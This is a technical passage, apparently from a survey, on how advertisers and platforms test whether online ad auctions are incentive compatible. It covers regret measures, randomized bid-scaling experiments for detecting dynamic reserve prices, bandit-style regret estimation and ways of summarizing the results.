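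This is a good argument against relying on the largest regret, but weaker evidence for the distance measure. Distance barely separates the Small and Threshold rules, and it ranks Two Triangle below Threshold even though bidders shade much less under Two Triangle. Across 54 combinations of market, payment rule and equilibrium calculation, distance had a correlation of 0.38 with the amount of shading, while the regret measures had no significant correlation with shading.

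In these exchanges, a trader's regret equals the amount by which its surplus falls short of its VCG surplus, but the two can differ in other auctions. In the slot auction, A's surplus is 0.48 under VCG and 0.20 under GSP, a gap of 0.28, while its regret under GSP is 0.22.

### Quick checks for value maximizers

The slope measure and envy both subtract payment from value, so they apply to utility maximizers. For value maximizers, they can indicate a gain from misreporting where there is none, or miss one that exists. GSP scores 0.61 on the slope measure when A's value varies between 0 and 12, and A's envy is 0.22 when its value is 10. But Ψ_v and Ψ_p are both zero, which Liu and colleagues note is generally true of GSP. Under VCG, the slope score is 1 and every bidder's envy is zero, yet B could get 42.9% more clicks at an acceptable price by overbidding.

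The slope measure also works poorly for advertisers who report a budget or target to an automated bidder. It gives a first-price auction a score of 0 even when the software must scale all bids by the same factor, although Alimohammadi and colleagues found that honest reports are optimal in that case.

For value maximizers, a quick check should test whether a higher bid ever wins a worse slot and whether winners pay their critical price. Wang and colleagues tested the shortlisting stage of their two-stage auction by multiplying each recorded bid by ten different factors. An ad passed if it reached the second stage at every factor above some minimum, or at none. They ran up to a million tests per dataset. This test needs no prices and no search for the best bid, but it can't detect a price that is too low, such as the price of 4 in the earlier example, where the ad needed a bid of 6 to reach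 the shortlist.

The reasoning behind envy leads to a price check that needs only one run with honest bids. When the auction meets the conditions under which envy is at least as large as regret, moving up to a higher slot costs a bidder at least as much as that slot's current winner pays. If every higher slot costs at least the bidder's limit per click, the bidder's regret on value must be zero. The bidder's regret on payment is also zero, because its bid doesn't affect its price within a slot.

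Under GSP, the first slot costs 8 per click. Liu and colleagues count a price as acceptable only if it is below the bidder's limit, and B's limit is also 8, so B passes the check. Under VCG, the slot costs 5.2, so B fails and the analyst has to rerun the auction with a higher bid. The rerun gives a price of 5.8, which confirms that B can gain.

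## Testing an auction by changing live bids

An advertiser can't rerun an auction, so it has to test different bids in new ones, where it may lose an impression it wanted or overpay for one. But it can then measure effects that an ordinary replay of logged auctions leaves out, such as how its bids change the reserve prices the seller sets later.

The US Justice Department's *With RPO, Advertisers Who Bid Higher Paid Pay Higher Prices Over Time*, a trial exhibit from its case against Google, illustrates how such a system works. In its example, two advertisers bid for ad space for which the publisher set a minimum price of $1. Google's Reserve Price Optimization raised the minimum to $2 for the advertiser whose past bids averaged $3, and to $1.50 for the one whose past bids averaged $2.

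*Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* examines how a buyer could use its own results to test whether each auction is a second-price auction with a fixed reserve price, and whether its bids today affect its reserve prices later. The paper's main warning is that several natural ways of testing for an effect on later reserve prices don't work.

### Adding to bids or scaling them

A seller who uses bids to earn as much as possible can lower the reserve price even after every bid rises by a fixed amount. A test that adds a fixed amount to every bid for a day and checks whether the reserve price rises the next day can therefore miss that the seller is using the bids.

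Suppose an advertiser has no rivals, and half its bids are 5 and half are 10.2. A reserve price of 10.2 sells half the impressions and earns 5.1 on average, while a reserve price of 5 sells them all and earns 5, so the seller chooses 10.2. If the advertiser adds 0.5 to every bid, a reserve price of 10.7 earns 5.35 on average and a reserve price of 5.5 earns 5.5, so the seller lowers the reserve price from 10.2 to 5.5. Because the reserve price fell when its bids rose, the advertiser might wrongly conclude that the seller isn't using its bids against it.

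To see when this can happen, let F(s) be the share of the original bids below s, and f(s) the density of bids around s. If the advertiser adds c to every bid, a reserve price of r sells to those that were originally above s = r − c. The seller's revenue is (s + c) · (1 − F(s)), and setting the derivative to zero gives

r = s + c = (1 − F(s)) / f(s).

As c grows, the best s falls, because the seller loses more from each unsold impression. If the hazard rate, f(s) / (1 − F(s)), never falls as s rises, a lower s makes the right-hand side larger, so r can't fall. *Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* proves that higher bids are guaranteed not to lower the reserve price only under this condition. Bids with a long tail of unusually high values often violate it.

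Multiplying all the bids by the same factor avoids the problem. If the advertiser raises every bid by 10%, each possible reserve price, also raised by 10%, earns 10% more, so the ranking of the options doesn't change. In the example, the reserve price rises from 10.2 to 11.22.

### Matching the seller's segments

Experimenters usually randomize as finely as they can, but randomly raising or lowering the bid in each auction fails if the seller sets one reserve price for a whole segment of traffic, such as all the mobile visitors to one website.

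Suppose the seller sets each segment's reserve price at half the advertiser's average bid there, and the advertiser normally bids 10. If the advertiser raises half its bids in every segment by 10% and lowers the other half by 10%, its average bid stays at 10 and the reserve price stays at 5. Both halves face the same reserve price the next day, so comparing them can't show how the advertiser's bids affect it. If the advertiser instead raises every bid by 10% in some segments and lowers every bid by 10% in the others, the reserve price becomes 5.5 in the first group and 4.5 in the second.

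The advertiser doesn't need to know the seller's exact segments. If the seller sets prices by website and device, an advertiser that changes its bids for whole websites still changes them together within each of the seller's segments. Using coarser segments leaves fewer of them to compare, but segments finer than the seller's are riskier because the seller's average then mixes raised and lowered bids.

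*Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* tested these designs on real display auction data. Unaligned random splits were inconclusive, but a buyer with aligned segments could measure both kinds of untruthfulness when it saw only the cost of each impression, not the reserve price. An earlier workshop version, *Statistical Tests of Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* by Munoz Medina, Lahaie and colleagues, reports that buyers could detect reserve price optimization at a reasonable cost, but that business constraints on the seller's reserve prices make detection harder. For example, if a contract capped the reserve price at 5, raising bids might have no visible effect even though the seller was using them to set the reserve.

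### Two conditions to test

*Testing Dynamic Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* builds on this work with two tests, which Deng describes in full. Listing every trick a seller might use and designing a test for each would be endless, so the tests look for violations of two general conditions:

- Each auction is truthful on its own.
- The surplus that an honest bidder can expect later doesn't depend on its earlier bids.

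Deng proves that a series of auctions is truthful for bidders with any degree of patience if and only if it meets both conditions. A bidder who cares only about today will bid honestly only if today's auction is truthful on its own. A more patient bidder loses almost nothing today from a tiny misreport, so any effect on later surplus could make the misreport worthwhile.

A seller who knew how patient each bidder was could design a truthful series that breaks these conditions, for instance by balancing a gain now against a loss later. Deng considers this unlikely in advertising, because an exchange deals with thousands of buyers through intermediaries and doesn't know how they weigh the future.

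### Testing single auctions

Advertisers who know their own bids and prices can simply check whether the two are equal. *Real-time Bidding for Online Advertising* (2013) used records that didn't state the type of auction, and counted any auction where the price equalled the bid as first-price. This check finds pure first-price auctions and some soft floors, but it would miss an auction that charges a mixture of the winner's bid and the next bid.

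Deng's test can detect such mixtures. In each auction, the advertiser multiplies its bid at random by 1 − α, 1 or 1 + α. It then calculates the slope measure's û(b) = b · x(b) − P(b), the surplus as if the bid were its true value. Here x(b) is the chance of winning. If the auction is truthful,

(û(v) − û((1 − α)v)) / α ≤ v · x(v) ≤ (û((1 + α)v) − û(v)) / α.

Myerson's formula gives the proof. In a truthful auction where losers pay nothing, û(v) is the integral of x(z) from 0 to v. Therefore

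û(v) − û((1 − α)v) = ∫ x(z) dz, from z = (1 − α)v to z = v.

The range of integration has width αv. A higher bid never wins less often in a truthful auction, so x(z) is at most x(v) throughout the range, and the integral is at most αv · x(v). Dividing by α gives the left side of the inequality. Between v and (1 + α)v, x(z) is at least x(v), so the same steps give the right side.

The inequality holds for every auction, so it also holds for the average over many auctions, even if the rivals and the reserve price keep changing. The advertiser estimates each term by averaging over the auctions where it made the corresponding bid. It needs only its bids, wins and the prices it paid.

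An advertiser can run this test without knowing its true value. The inequality holds for any starting bid, so an advertiser that usually shades its bids can test around those bids.

Suppose a bidder starts from a bid of 10 for a single item, the highest rival bid is spread evenly between 0 and 20, and α is 10%. In a second-price auction, û is 2.025 at a bid of 9, 2.5 at 10 and 3.025 at 11. A mixed auction that puts 20% weight on the winner's own bid reduces all three values by 20%.

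| Auction | Lower bound | Value won | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 4.75 | 5 | 5.25 |
| 20% first-price | 3.80 | 5 | 4.20 |
| First-price | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The mixed auction fails because its upper bound is below the value won. If an auction's price fell as the bid rose, the lower bound could be too high instead.

A larger α makes the estimates more precise, because the standard errors of the two bounds are proportional to 1/α. Detecting the 20% mixture by a margin of two standard errors takes about 11,000 auctions at each bid with α = 10%, and about 570,000 with α = 1%. But a larger α widens the gap between the bounds. With α = 10%, a mixture with a weight below about 4.8% satisfies the inequality, so it would pass however many auctions the advertiser entered. With α = 1%, that limit falls to about 0.5%.

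The bidder's loss grows roughly with the square of α. In the second-price auction above, a bidder whose true value is 10 loses 1% of its surplus when its bid changes by 10%, and 0.01% when it changes by 1%.

Like the slope measure, the test uses only small changes. In the GSP auction between A, B and C, all three terms of the inequality equal 1 for A, so the test misses A's gain from dropping to the second slot.

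### Testing for effects on later days

In Deng's second test, the advertiser scales its bids for one day and looks for effects on later days. On day 0, it draws a random factor aⱼ for each segment j, evenly between 1 − η and 1 + η, and multiplies all its bids in that segment by the factor. From day 1, it bids honestly everywhere. On a later day, it calculates its average surplus Uⱼ in each of the J segments, and then

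μ = (1/J) · Σⱼ (aⱼ − 1) · Uⱼ.

If earlier bids have no effect on later surplus, the expected value of Uⱼ is the same whatever aⱼ was. Since aⱼ − 1 averages zero, the expected value of μ is also zero.

A negative μ suggests that high bids led to higher reserve prices. A positive μ suggests that the seller punished low bids, for instance by inviting the advertiser to fewer auctions (throttling). The same test covers both, so the advertiser doesn't have to guess which the seller uses.

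In the earlier example, a bidder has no rivals and has values spread evenly between 0 and 10. The seller sets the reserve price at the median of the day-0 bids, which is 5aⱼ.

| Factor on day 0 | Later reserve price | Later average surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 1.2 | 6 | 0.80 |

With η = 20%, μ averages −0.033. With η = 10%, it averages −0.008, about a quarter as large, and the standard error is half as large. Doubling the noise therefore doubles the ratio of the effect to its error. If the segments are all alike and have plenty of traffic, detecting the effect at two standard errors takes about 75 segments with η = 20% and about 300 with η = 10%.

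Much of the error comes from chance differences in which segments get high factors. An advertiser can reduce this error by subtracting from Uⱼ the segment's surplus on a day before the test. The earlier surplus can't depend on the random factor, so subtracting it doesn't bias the result. This adjustment is particularly useful when some segments are much more profitable than others.

The advertiser can run both tests on the same traffic. It scales the bids for whole segments on day 0, then varies individual bids at random from day 1 on. The single-auction test uses all the bids from day 1 on, and the test across days uses only the auctions in that period where the advertiser left its bid unchanged.

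### Results on Google's auction records

Deng tried both tests on more than 20 million auction records from Google's ad exchange. The records covered a week of auctions that one large advertiser had entered, and included the rivals' bids. Deng simulated the auction rules, so the results show what the tests can detect, not what the exchange was doing. The simulations also kept the rivals' bids fixed at their recorded values.

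The simulated seller divided the traffic by publisher and device type (mobile or desktop). It used the bids from day 0 to set a revenue-maximizing reserve price in each segment and kept those prices for the next six days. It ran second-price auctions on day 1, then raised the weight on the winner's own bid by 0.2 each day, reaching a pure first-price auction on day 6.

The table shows the noise levels at which each test found a violation. Deng tried 1%, 5% and 9% for single auctions, and 10%, 20% and 30% for effects across days.

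| Day | First-price weight | Single-auction test | Test across days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None | 10%, 20%, 30% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 5%, 9% | 10%, 20%, 30% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1%, 5%, 9% | 10%, 20%, 30% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1%, 5%, 9% | 10%, 20%, 30% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1%, 5%, 9% | 20%, 30% |
| 6 | 1 | 1%, 5%, 9% | None |

The single-auction test correctly found nothing on day 1, since a second-price auction is truthful on its own. It missed only the 0.2 mixture at 1% noise. With 9% noise, the estimates for the second-price auction were precise enough to confirm that the value won lay between the two bounds. Deng treats this as ruling out an untruthful auction, but in general it doesn't, because A's GSP auction is untruthful and also satisfies the inequality.

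The advertiser lost more surplus in the test across days, because that test needed larger changes to the bids. The table gives the average share lost per segment on day 0. Exact segments match the seller's, while coarse segments combine mobile and desktop traffic for each publisher.

| Noise | Coarse segments | Exact segments |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.89% | 0.98% |
| 20% | 3.11% | 3.51% |
| 30% | 7.83% | 7.36% |
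| 40% | 12.70% | 12.68% |

The losses grow almost with the square of the noise, as in the simple example for single auctions. Noise of 20% looks like a good choice for this advertiser. With it, the test detected the reserve prices on day 5, which it did not do with 10%, and the losses were less than half those at 30%. Coarse segments worked about as well as exact ones, which is encouraging for an advertiser that can only guess how the seller divides its traffic. But the coarse segments differed from the exact ones only by device type, so a worse guess could do more harm.

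These percentages exclude segments with fewer than 100 impressions and segments where an honest bidder would have earned no surplus. A smaller advertiser would get less precise results. An advertiser with 1% as many auctions would have standard errors about ten times as large in the single-auction test.

Deng also simulated a seller who doesn't use reserve prices in this way. The seller runs plain second-price auctions for several days and records the advertiser's average surplus. On the last day, it compares this average with a forecast of what the advertiser would earn that day without a reserve price:

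| Version | If past surplus reaches the forecast | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Enters every auction, for a fee equal to the forecast | Shut out |
| Negative | Enters every auction, for a fee equal to the forecast | Faces a reserve price but no fee |
| Positive | Enters every auction, for half that fee | Shut out |

In the zero version, the advertiser expects no surplus on the last day either way, so it has no reason to change its earlier bids. In the negative version, it does better if its past surplus looks low. In the positive version, it does better if its past surplus looks high, so it has a reason to overbid.

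The test gave the expected sign in each case. When the seller averaged over two earlier days, 20% noise was enough to detect the two untruthful versions. When it averaged over four, the changed bids from day 0 had less influence, and 40% noise was needed to detect the untruthful versions. Deng knows of no exchange that uses such a system, but the simulation shows that the test can detect more than dynamic reserve prices. It also shows that an advertiser may need to change its bids for several days if the seller averages over a long period.

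### Reserve prices in first-price auctions

The test across days finds nothing on day 6 because an honest winner in a first-price auction pays its full value. Its surplus is zero at any reserve price, so Uⱼ is zero in every segment and μ is also zero. On day 5, an honest bidder still has a fifth of the surplus it would have in a second-price auction with the same reserve price, so the reserve price affects Uⱼ and the test can detect it.

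A reserve price can cost bidders money in a first-price auction because they normally shade their bids, meaning they bid less than their values. It would be harmless if they bid their full values. Suppose a bidder with a value of 10 faces a highest rival bid of 4. Without a reserve price, it can win at just over 4, for a surplus of nearly 6. With a reserve price of 7, its surplus is at most 3.

Sellers still adjust reserve prices in first-price auctions. *Optimizing Floors in First Price Auctions* (2023) describes a system at Yahoo that recalculates them every day. Yahoo sets random reserve prices on 1% of its traffic to learn how each demand-side platform's bids respond, then chooses the prices with the highest expected revenue. By contrast, an internal Google document, another exhibit in the Justice Department's case, lists the loss of the existing reserve price optimization among the changes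 that came with its exchange's move to first-price auctions. So an advertiser can't tell from the auction format alone whether its bids affect later prices.

Counting wins instead of surplus would solve the problem in many cases. In the example with values between 0 and 10, an honest bidder wins 50% of later auctions if it left its day-0 bids unchanged, 45% if it raised them by 10%, and 55% if it lowered them by 10%. These percentages are the same under first-price and second-price rules.

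Alternatively, the advertiser could run the test around its usual shaded bids, return to them from day 1, and measure its real surplus. Automated bidding software would have to keep the same shading rule in every segment. Otherwise it might respond to the new reserve prices, and the result would mix the seller's behaviour with the software's.

### Choosing test bids as results come in

Deng's tests can show that an auction isn't truthful, but they don't measure how much the advertiser could gain by misreporting. *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* estimates this gain, called expected regret, directly by trying many different bids and concentrating on the most promising ones.

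The advertiser first makes a list B of possible bids and tries each of them once. Then, at every step, it enters n auctions and goes through this procedure:

1. Calculate an optimistic estimate of the surplus from each bid on the list.
2. Choose the m bids with the highest optimistic estimates.
3. Divide the n auctions at random into m + 1 equal blocks, use one of the m bids in each of the first m blocks, and bid honestly in the last.
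4. Record the average wins and payments in each block and update the estimates.

For a bidder with a known value v, the optimistic estimate at step t is

v · x̂(b) − P̂(b) + 2U · √(2(m + 1) · ln t / (n · N(b))).

Here x̂(b) and P̂(b) are the average wins and payments so far with bid b, N(b) is the number of times the advertiser has tried that bid, and U is the largest possible gain or loss in one auction. The last term is a bonus for uncertainty that shrinks as the advertiser tries the bid more often.

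For example, suppose U = 10, n = 1,000, m = 4 and t = 100. A bid of 6 has earned an average of 2.0 over 50 tries, and a bid of 8 has earned an average of 1.6 over 5 tries. Their bonuses are 0.6 and 1.9, so their optimistic estimates are 2.6 and 3.5. The algorithm ranks the bid of 8 first because its true surplus could still be higher. If further tries confirm the 1.6 average, the bonus shrinks and the algorithm switches to another bid.

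This method loses less surplus than trying bids at random, because most of the tests go to bids that bring a good surplus. An advertiser that just wants to find its best bid can also use it as a bidding strategy.

At each step, the regret estimate is the surplus in the best of the m test blocks minus the surplus in the honest block. The paper proves that the average of these estimates over T steps falls short of the true regret by at most a constant times

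(|B| / T) · (ln T / n + √(ln T / n)),

where |B| is the number of bids on the list. The error therefore shrinks almost in proportion to the number of steps. But the constant depends on how close the best bid is to the next best, and it can be large.

The paper's simulation settings show how large the allowed error can be. The simulations used 1,000 possible bids, and the longest runs had 2,000 steps, with up to 1,024 auctions in each. If U is 10 and the surplus of the closest competing bid is within 1 of the best, the full formula allows an error of more than 11. The simulated bidder valued a click at 9.5, so its regret could never be that high. The result shows how the error shrinks, but an advertiser can't use it as a margin of error.

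The guarantee also covers only underestimates. Picking the best of several noisy blocks tends to overstate the gain, so the advertiser should measure the chosen bid's gain again in new auctions.

In the simulations, the bidder competed under GSP for five slots against 20 rivals, whose bids were spread evenly between 0 and 10. The algorithm's error fell almost in proportion to n, and it did better than choosing bids at random or usually repeating the best bids so far. Dividing 1,024 auctions into 8 blocks worked best. With fewer blocks, the algorithm tries fewer bids at each step, and with many more, each block has too few auctions for a reliable average.

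### Finding the worst value

To find the largest regret any client could have, a demand-side platform must search every pair of true value and misreport, or about a million if there are 1,000 possible bids.

Fortunately, the platform doesn't need a separate experiment for each value, because the wins and payments depend on the bid alone. Suppose tests of a GSP auction against rivals who bid 8 and 4 show that a bid of 6 brings 0.07 clicks for 0.28, and a bid of 9 brings 0.10 clicks for 0.80. Any bidder with a value v above 8 would get the first slot by bidding honestly, so its gain from bidding 6 is

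(0.07v − 0.28) − (0.10v − 0.80) = 0.52 − 0.03v.

The gain is largest for values just above 8, and two test bids are enough to calculate it for every value above 8.

The algorithm for the worst value works like the one for a known value, but adds the bonus for uncertainty to the estimated gain from each pair. The size of the bonus depends on whichever of the two bids the platform has tried less often, since a gain is uncertain if either of its parts is. The proven error is larger, at most a constant times

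(|B| / T) · (|B| · ln T / n + √(|B| · ln T / n)).

In the simulations, 4 blocks worked best for this problem.

An improved version also swaps the roles of value and misreport. If the platform tries bids of 6 and 9, it can estimate the gain from bidding 6 with a value of 9, and from bidding 9 with a value of 6. Eight different bids give 56 such pairs at each step, compared with seven when only one bid is treated as the true value. This version had a smaller measured error in the simulations and has a better guarantee for any given number of blocks. But it takes the maximum over many more noisy estimates, and the paper reports that its estimate sometimes exceeded even the worst-off bidder's true regret.

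Both versions assume that conditions stay the same throughout the test. If the algorithm tries a bid of 6 mostly in the morning and a bid of 8 mostly in the evening, a change in competition could look like a difference between the bids. Comparing each test bid with the honest bid in the same step reduces this problem, because the advertiser assigns those auctions to blocks at random.

Dynamic reserve prices also violate the assumption that bids don't affect later auctions. The algorithm mixes many different bids within the same traffic, so they all face the reserve price the seller sets from that mixture. It can measure the gain from one low bid at that price, but not the gain from bidding low for weeks to bring the price down. An advertiser should therefore test whether bids affect later days before relying on the result.

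### How many tests a guarantee would need

Proving that an auction is always truthful can take too many tests to be practical. Milionis and Pires (2026), in *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms*, study a tester who can choose every bidder's bid and see the outcome. Even if each of n bidders has only two possible bids, finding a single violation can take on the order of 2ⁿ tests, where 2ⁿ is about a million for 20 bidders and a billion for 30.

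Milionis and Pires therefore ask only whether an auction is far from truthful. They define the distance as the smallest share of bid combinations whose outcomes would have to change to make the auction truthful. To test the allocation, they pick one bidder at random, fix random bids for the others, and try two bids for the chosen bidder. If the higher bid wins less, the auction fails. A truthful auction never fails this test. With n bidders and bids from 0 to m, repeating the test on the order of n · log(m) / ε times catches an allocation rule at distance ε or more with good probability. They prove that no method can do much better.

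This distance is very different from regret. An auction that sets an absurd price for one combination in a million is very close to truthful by this measure, yet a bidder facing that combination could gain a large amount by misreporting. Milionis and Pires point out that neither measure can replace the other, and they leave testing for small regret to later work.

An advertiser can't run a test that requires control of its rivals' bids. Such a test would suit a platform or a regulator with access to a copy of the auction code. If an advertiser tests the auction by changing its own live bids, a pass is evidence about the bids it tried and the rivals it faced.

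### A design checklist

1. Run a trial without changing any bids. Assign auctions and segments to groups as planned, and check that the groups get similar results. A clear difference points to a fault in the assignment or the records.
2. Multiply bids by random factors instead of adding to them. Randomize by auction for the single-auction test and by whole segment for effects across days.
3. Give each group its own budget. With a shared budget, the raised bids can use up money that the other bids needed, which would look like an effect of the auction.
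4. Stop automated software from adjusting bids during the test, or at least make it apply the same rule to every group.
5. Use data from the trial to estimate how many auctions and segments the test needs, and choose the noise level that gives enough precision at an acceptable cost.
6. Try some bids far below and far above the usual ones, since small changes can miss the gain from moving to another slot.
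7. Decide in advance which days and noise levels count. An advertiser that checks 20 combinations at the 95% confidence level should expect about one false alarm even if the auction is truthful.
8. Repeat the test across days with new random factors. The seller may change its rules, and a single draw can favour the better segments by chance.

### Testing for a value maximizer

A value maximizer can't rely on tests that use surplus. Like the slope measure, Deng's single-auction test can fail GSP when there are several slots but passes VCG, even though VCG, not GSP, gives a value maximizer a reason to overbid.

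The advertiser should instead bid its limit m in some auctions and more than m in others, chosen at random, and measure how often it wins the first slot at a price below m in each group. If every slot sells at its critical price, any extra first-slot wins from bidding above m come at prices of m or more, so the two rates should be about equal. If the rate is higher in the group with raised bids, an honest bid sometimes failed to win the first slot when a higher bid would have won it for less than m. In the earlier VCG auction between A, B and C, B would never win the first slot by bidding its limit of 8, but would always win it at 5.8 by bidding just over 10.

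The average price can be below an advertiser's limit even when some purchases are above it. If the limit is 10 and the advertiser's raised bids win extra slots at 12 and 6 equally often, the average is 9, but half of those slots cost more than the limit. We should therefore measure the test's harm to the advertiser by the number of impressions it buys above its limit, as well as any money it spends on them.

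Measuring regret on payment may not require an experiment. Google's *Bid data sharing* explains that buyers on its exchange are told the lowest bid that would have won each auction, whether they won or lost. Google announced this feedback as part of its switch to first-price auctions. If a winner bid and paid 10 and the reported minimum was 6, its regret on payment in that auction was 40%.

An advertiser can check the reported minimums with a few live bids. Suppose the reported minimum was 6 or less in 40% of the auctions where the advertiser bid 10. If it bids just over 6 in a random sample of similar auctions, it should win about 40% of them. A much lower share would suggest that the reported minimums are wrong, or that the exchange treats low bids differently.

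To test for effects on later days, a value maximizer can scale its bids by segment as in Deng's test, but compare the clicks it wins afterward instead of its surplus. It can avoid paying more than its limit by only lowering bids on day 0, for example with factors between 0.6 and 1. The calculation must then subtract the average factor, 0.8, instead of 1. If segments with lower bids on day 0 win more clicks later, the seller is probably using the bids to set reserve prices.

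## Summarising, reporting and judging the result

A replay or a live test produces thousands of gains, one for each bidder in each auction. Reducing them to a single number requires several choices, which can make the same auction look almost truthful or far from truthful.

### The Taobao figures

Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 page requests at random from a day of Taobao's logs. They multiplied each bidder's bid by each of 100 random factors between 0 and 2 and kept the most profitable result. They also tested a first-price auction that ranks ads by a fixed formula.

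| Goal of the auction | Ψ_v, both auctions | Ψ_p, neural auction | Ψ_p, first-price auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0 | 0.042% | 13.312% |
| Revenue and click rate | 0 | 0.059% | 21.616% |
| Revenue and purchase rate | 0 | 0.118% | 19.280% |
| Revenue and value of sales | 0 | 0.028% | 16.400% |

The first-price figures are 160 to 590 times as large as the neural auction's, a gap too wide for search error to explain. The random factors are about 0.02 apart on average, so a first-price winner who could keep its slot at 70% of its bid would typically find a saving of 28% instead of 30%. The zeros for Ψ_v also limit how common gains can be. If the search finds no gain in 1,000 random requests, we can be 95% confident that it would find one in fewer than 0.3% of all requests.

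This result is good evidence that an advertiser with a price cap in each auction had little to gain on average from the misreports tested. That conclusion depends on treating logged bids as true price caps and on which features the replay recomputed. It doesn't apply to utility maximizers, because plain GSP also scores zero on both measures even though they can gain by misreporting in it.

The 0.042% figure is an average of bidders' largest possible savings, although Liu and colleagues describe it as the most an advertiser could save. The average would be the same if every winner could save 0.042%, or if one winner in a thousand could save 42% and the rest nothing.

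It is also unclear which bidders they averaged over. If they counted losers as zeros and had about 30 candidates for three slots, as Zhu and colleagues did, Ψ_p could never exceed 10%. All four first-price figures are above 10%, so they must have left the losers out or had far fewer candidates.

### A percentage of what?

In the GSP auction between A, B and C, A could gain 0.22 per page view by dropping to the second slot. That is 110% of its honest surplus, 27.5% of its honest payment, or 22% of the value of its clicks. The percentage of click value is usually the safest to report, for the reasons given earlier.

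Qiu and colleagues divide by honest surplus to get their figures of 2.3% and, for the multi-stage system with GSP, 9.4%. But their formula adds up the percentages of all winners on a page instead of averaging them. With five ads per page, 2.3% would be about 0.46% per winner. They also say they transformed their results to protect business secrets. This probably didn't change the ranking of the two systems, but the published percentages may not be the real ones.

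Qiu and colleagues assume utility maximizers, as do all the other recent studies in this section, so their GSP figure doesn't contradict the zero that Liu and colleagues report.

The average saving also depends on how advertisers are weighted. Suppose a small advertiser pays 1 and could have paid 0.50, while a large one pays 100 and could have paid 95. The average saving is 27.5% if both count equally, and 5.4% if they are weighted by what they pay. Equal weighting is better for judging how the auction treats a typical advertiser, and weighting by payment is better for judging how much revenue depends on honest bids.

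*MIRT* (Elahi, Soumalias and colleagues, 2026) divides advertisers' total gain from misreporting by their total utility from truthful reporting. This prevents a bidder with almost no surplus from dominating the result, which can happen when each bidder's percentage gain is averaged. The paper tests two earlier auctions that arrange ads in a feed and train a network to keep regret low. In simulations, advertisers could gain more than 10% of their utility by misreporting.

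### Averages and rare large gains

Two auctions can have the same average regret but very different risks. For example, every winner in auction X might be able to cut its payment by 0.1%, while in auction Y one winner in 500 could cut its payment by half and the rest could save nothing.

| Summary | Auction X | Auction Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Median | 0.1% | 0 |
| 99th percentile | 0.1% | 0 |
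| Largest | 0.1% | 50% |
| Share of winners with a gain | 100% | 0.2% |

X and Y have the same mean, and the 99th percentile for Y is zero even though some of its winners could gain by misreporting. A random sample of 1,000 winners from Y has a 13.5% chance of including none who could gain, in which case every summary would be zero.

Neural auctions have rare large regrets. Maor Lotan, Talgam-Cohen and Romano (2024), in *Conformalized Strategy-Proof Auctions*, tested RegretNet on 10,000 simulated auctions with two bidders and three items, each worth between 0 and 1 to each bidder. The average regret was 0.011 and the largest was 0.164, about 15 times as high. The largest regret rose as they tested more auctions. A maximum is therefore hard to interpret without the sample size, and comparing maxima from samples of different sizes tends to make the auction tested on the larger sample look worse.

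The share of auctions in which a bidder could gain by misreporting has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't measure the size of the gain. *When Privacy Moves ML-Mediated Decisions On Device* (Sarkar, 2026) simulates ad auctions that run on users' devices. Each ad's ranking score is its bid multiplied by a relevance factor and a factor that slows its spending. The winner pays the runner-up's score plus one, although scores and bids are in different units.

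Suppose two advertisers have the same two factors, 0.8 and 0.5. One bids 1,000 and scores 400. The other values the sale at 800, so an honest bid scores 320 and loses. If it bids 1,100 instead, it scores 440, wins, and pays 401, for a gain of 399.

Sarkar found that 98.23% of the auctions with at least two bidders allowed a profitable misreport. When the winner instead paid the critical price (1,000 in this example), Sarkar found none in the simulation. This is convincing evidence of a fault in the pricing rule. The fault would also apply to value maximizers, since a bidder with a limit of 800 could win at 401 by overbidding.

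But the 98% figure counts a gain of 1 the same as a gain of 399, so it doesn't measure how serious the fault is. In a first-price auction with honest bids, almost every winner could save something, so the share would be close to 100% whether the typical saving was a cent or half the price. The share also depends on the number of bidders. If each of ten bidders independently has a 5% chance of a profitable misreport, about 40% of auctions contain at least one. It is more useful to count bidders instead of auctions, and to include only bidders whose gain is above a stated minimum.

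### Gains that need hindsight

As the earlier pair of GSP auctions showed, average ex-post regret can exceed what a bidder could gain in practice. The gap depends on what the bidder knows when it bids. Suppose a bidder with a value of 10 enters first-price auctions where the only rival bids 2 half the time and 8 half the time. An honest bid earns nothing. With hindsight, the bidder could gain 8 in the first case and 2 in the second, or 5 on average.

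If the bidder has to use the same bid in both, its best choice is just over 2, which wins half the time and gains 8 when it wins, for an average of 4. The ex-post average therefore overstates the bidder's expected regret by a quarter.

Real bidders are usually somewhere in between. If the rival bids 2 at night and 8 during the day, a bidder that notices this can collect the full 5. If the bidder instead has a signal that correctly predicts the rival's bid 90% of the time, it can bid just over 2 when the signal is low, for an average gain of 7.2, and just over 8 when the signal is high, for a gain of 2. Its overall average gain is then 4.6. So a report of expected regret should describe what the bidder could base its bid on, such as the hour, the website or the type of user.

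Randomness inside the auction raises the same issue. *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* describes an auction in which several advertisers influence one generated image. It reports regret below 4%, calculated by averaging over the image generator's random draws before searching for the best bid. This result covers only two sets of prompts and payments based on Myerson's formula, which are slow to compute. With payments modelled on VCG, which are faster to compute, most regrets on the same measure were below 10%.

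The paper also gives ex-post figures for the faster payments, where the advertiser can choose its misreport to suit a particular draw. When the auction picked the best of 50 candidate images, the average relative regret was below 15% for each of five sets of prompts, with a lowest average of 7%. These tests used different prompts and more candidate images, so the increase from 10% to 15% doesn't isolate the effect of hindsight. "4% regret" would be a poor description of the whole design, because the 4% is an upper limit across the values tested with the slow payments, while the 15% is a limit on averages with the fast ones.

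### Rejecting auctions that look risky

Maor Lotan and colleagues propose a way to limit rare large regrets. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's past errors into a margin for its next prediction. The auctioneer chooses a regret limit and an acceptable risk, say 1%, and then goes through these steps:

1. Train a second model to predict the largest regret of any bidder in an auction from the bids.
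2. Take 10,000 new auctions in which the true values are known, and subtract the predicted regret from the actual regret in each.
3. Sort these errors from lowest to highest and take the 9,901st as the margin.
4. Accept a later auction only if its predicted regret is at most the limit minus the margin.

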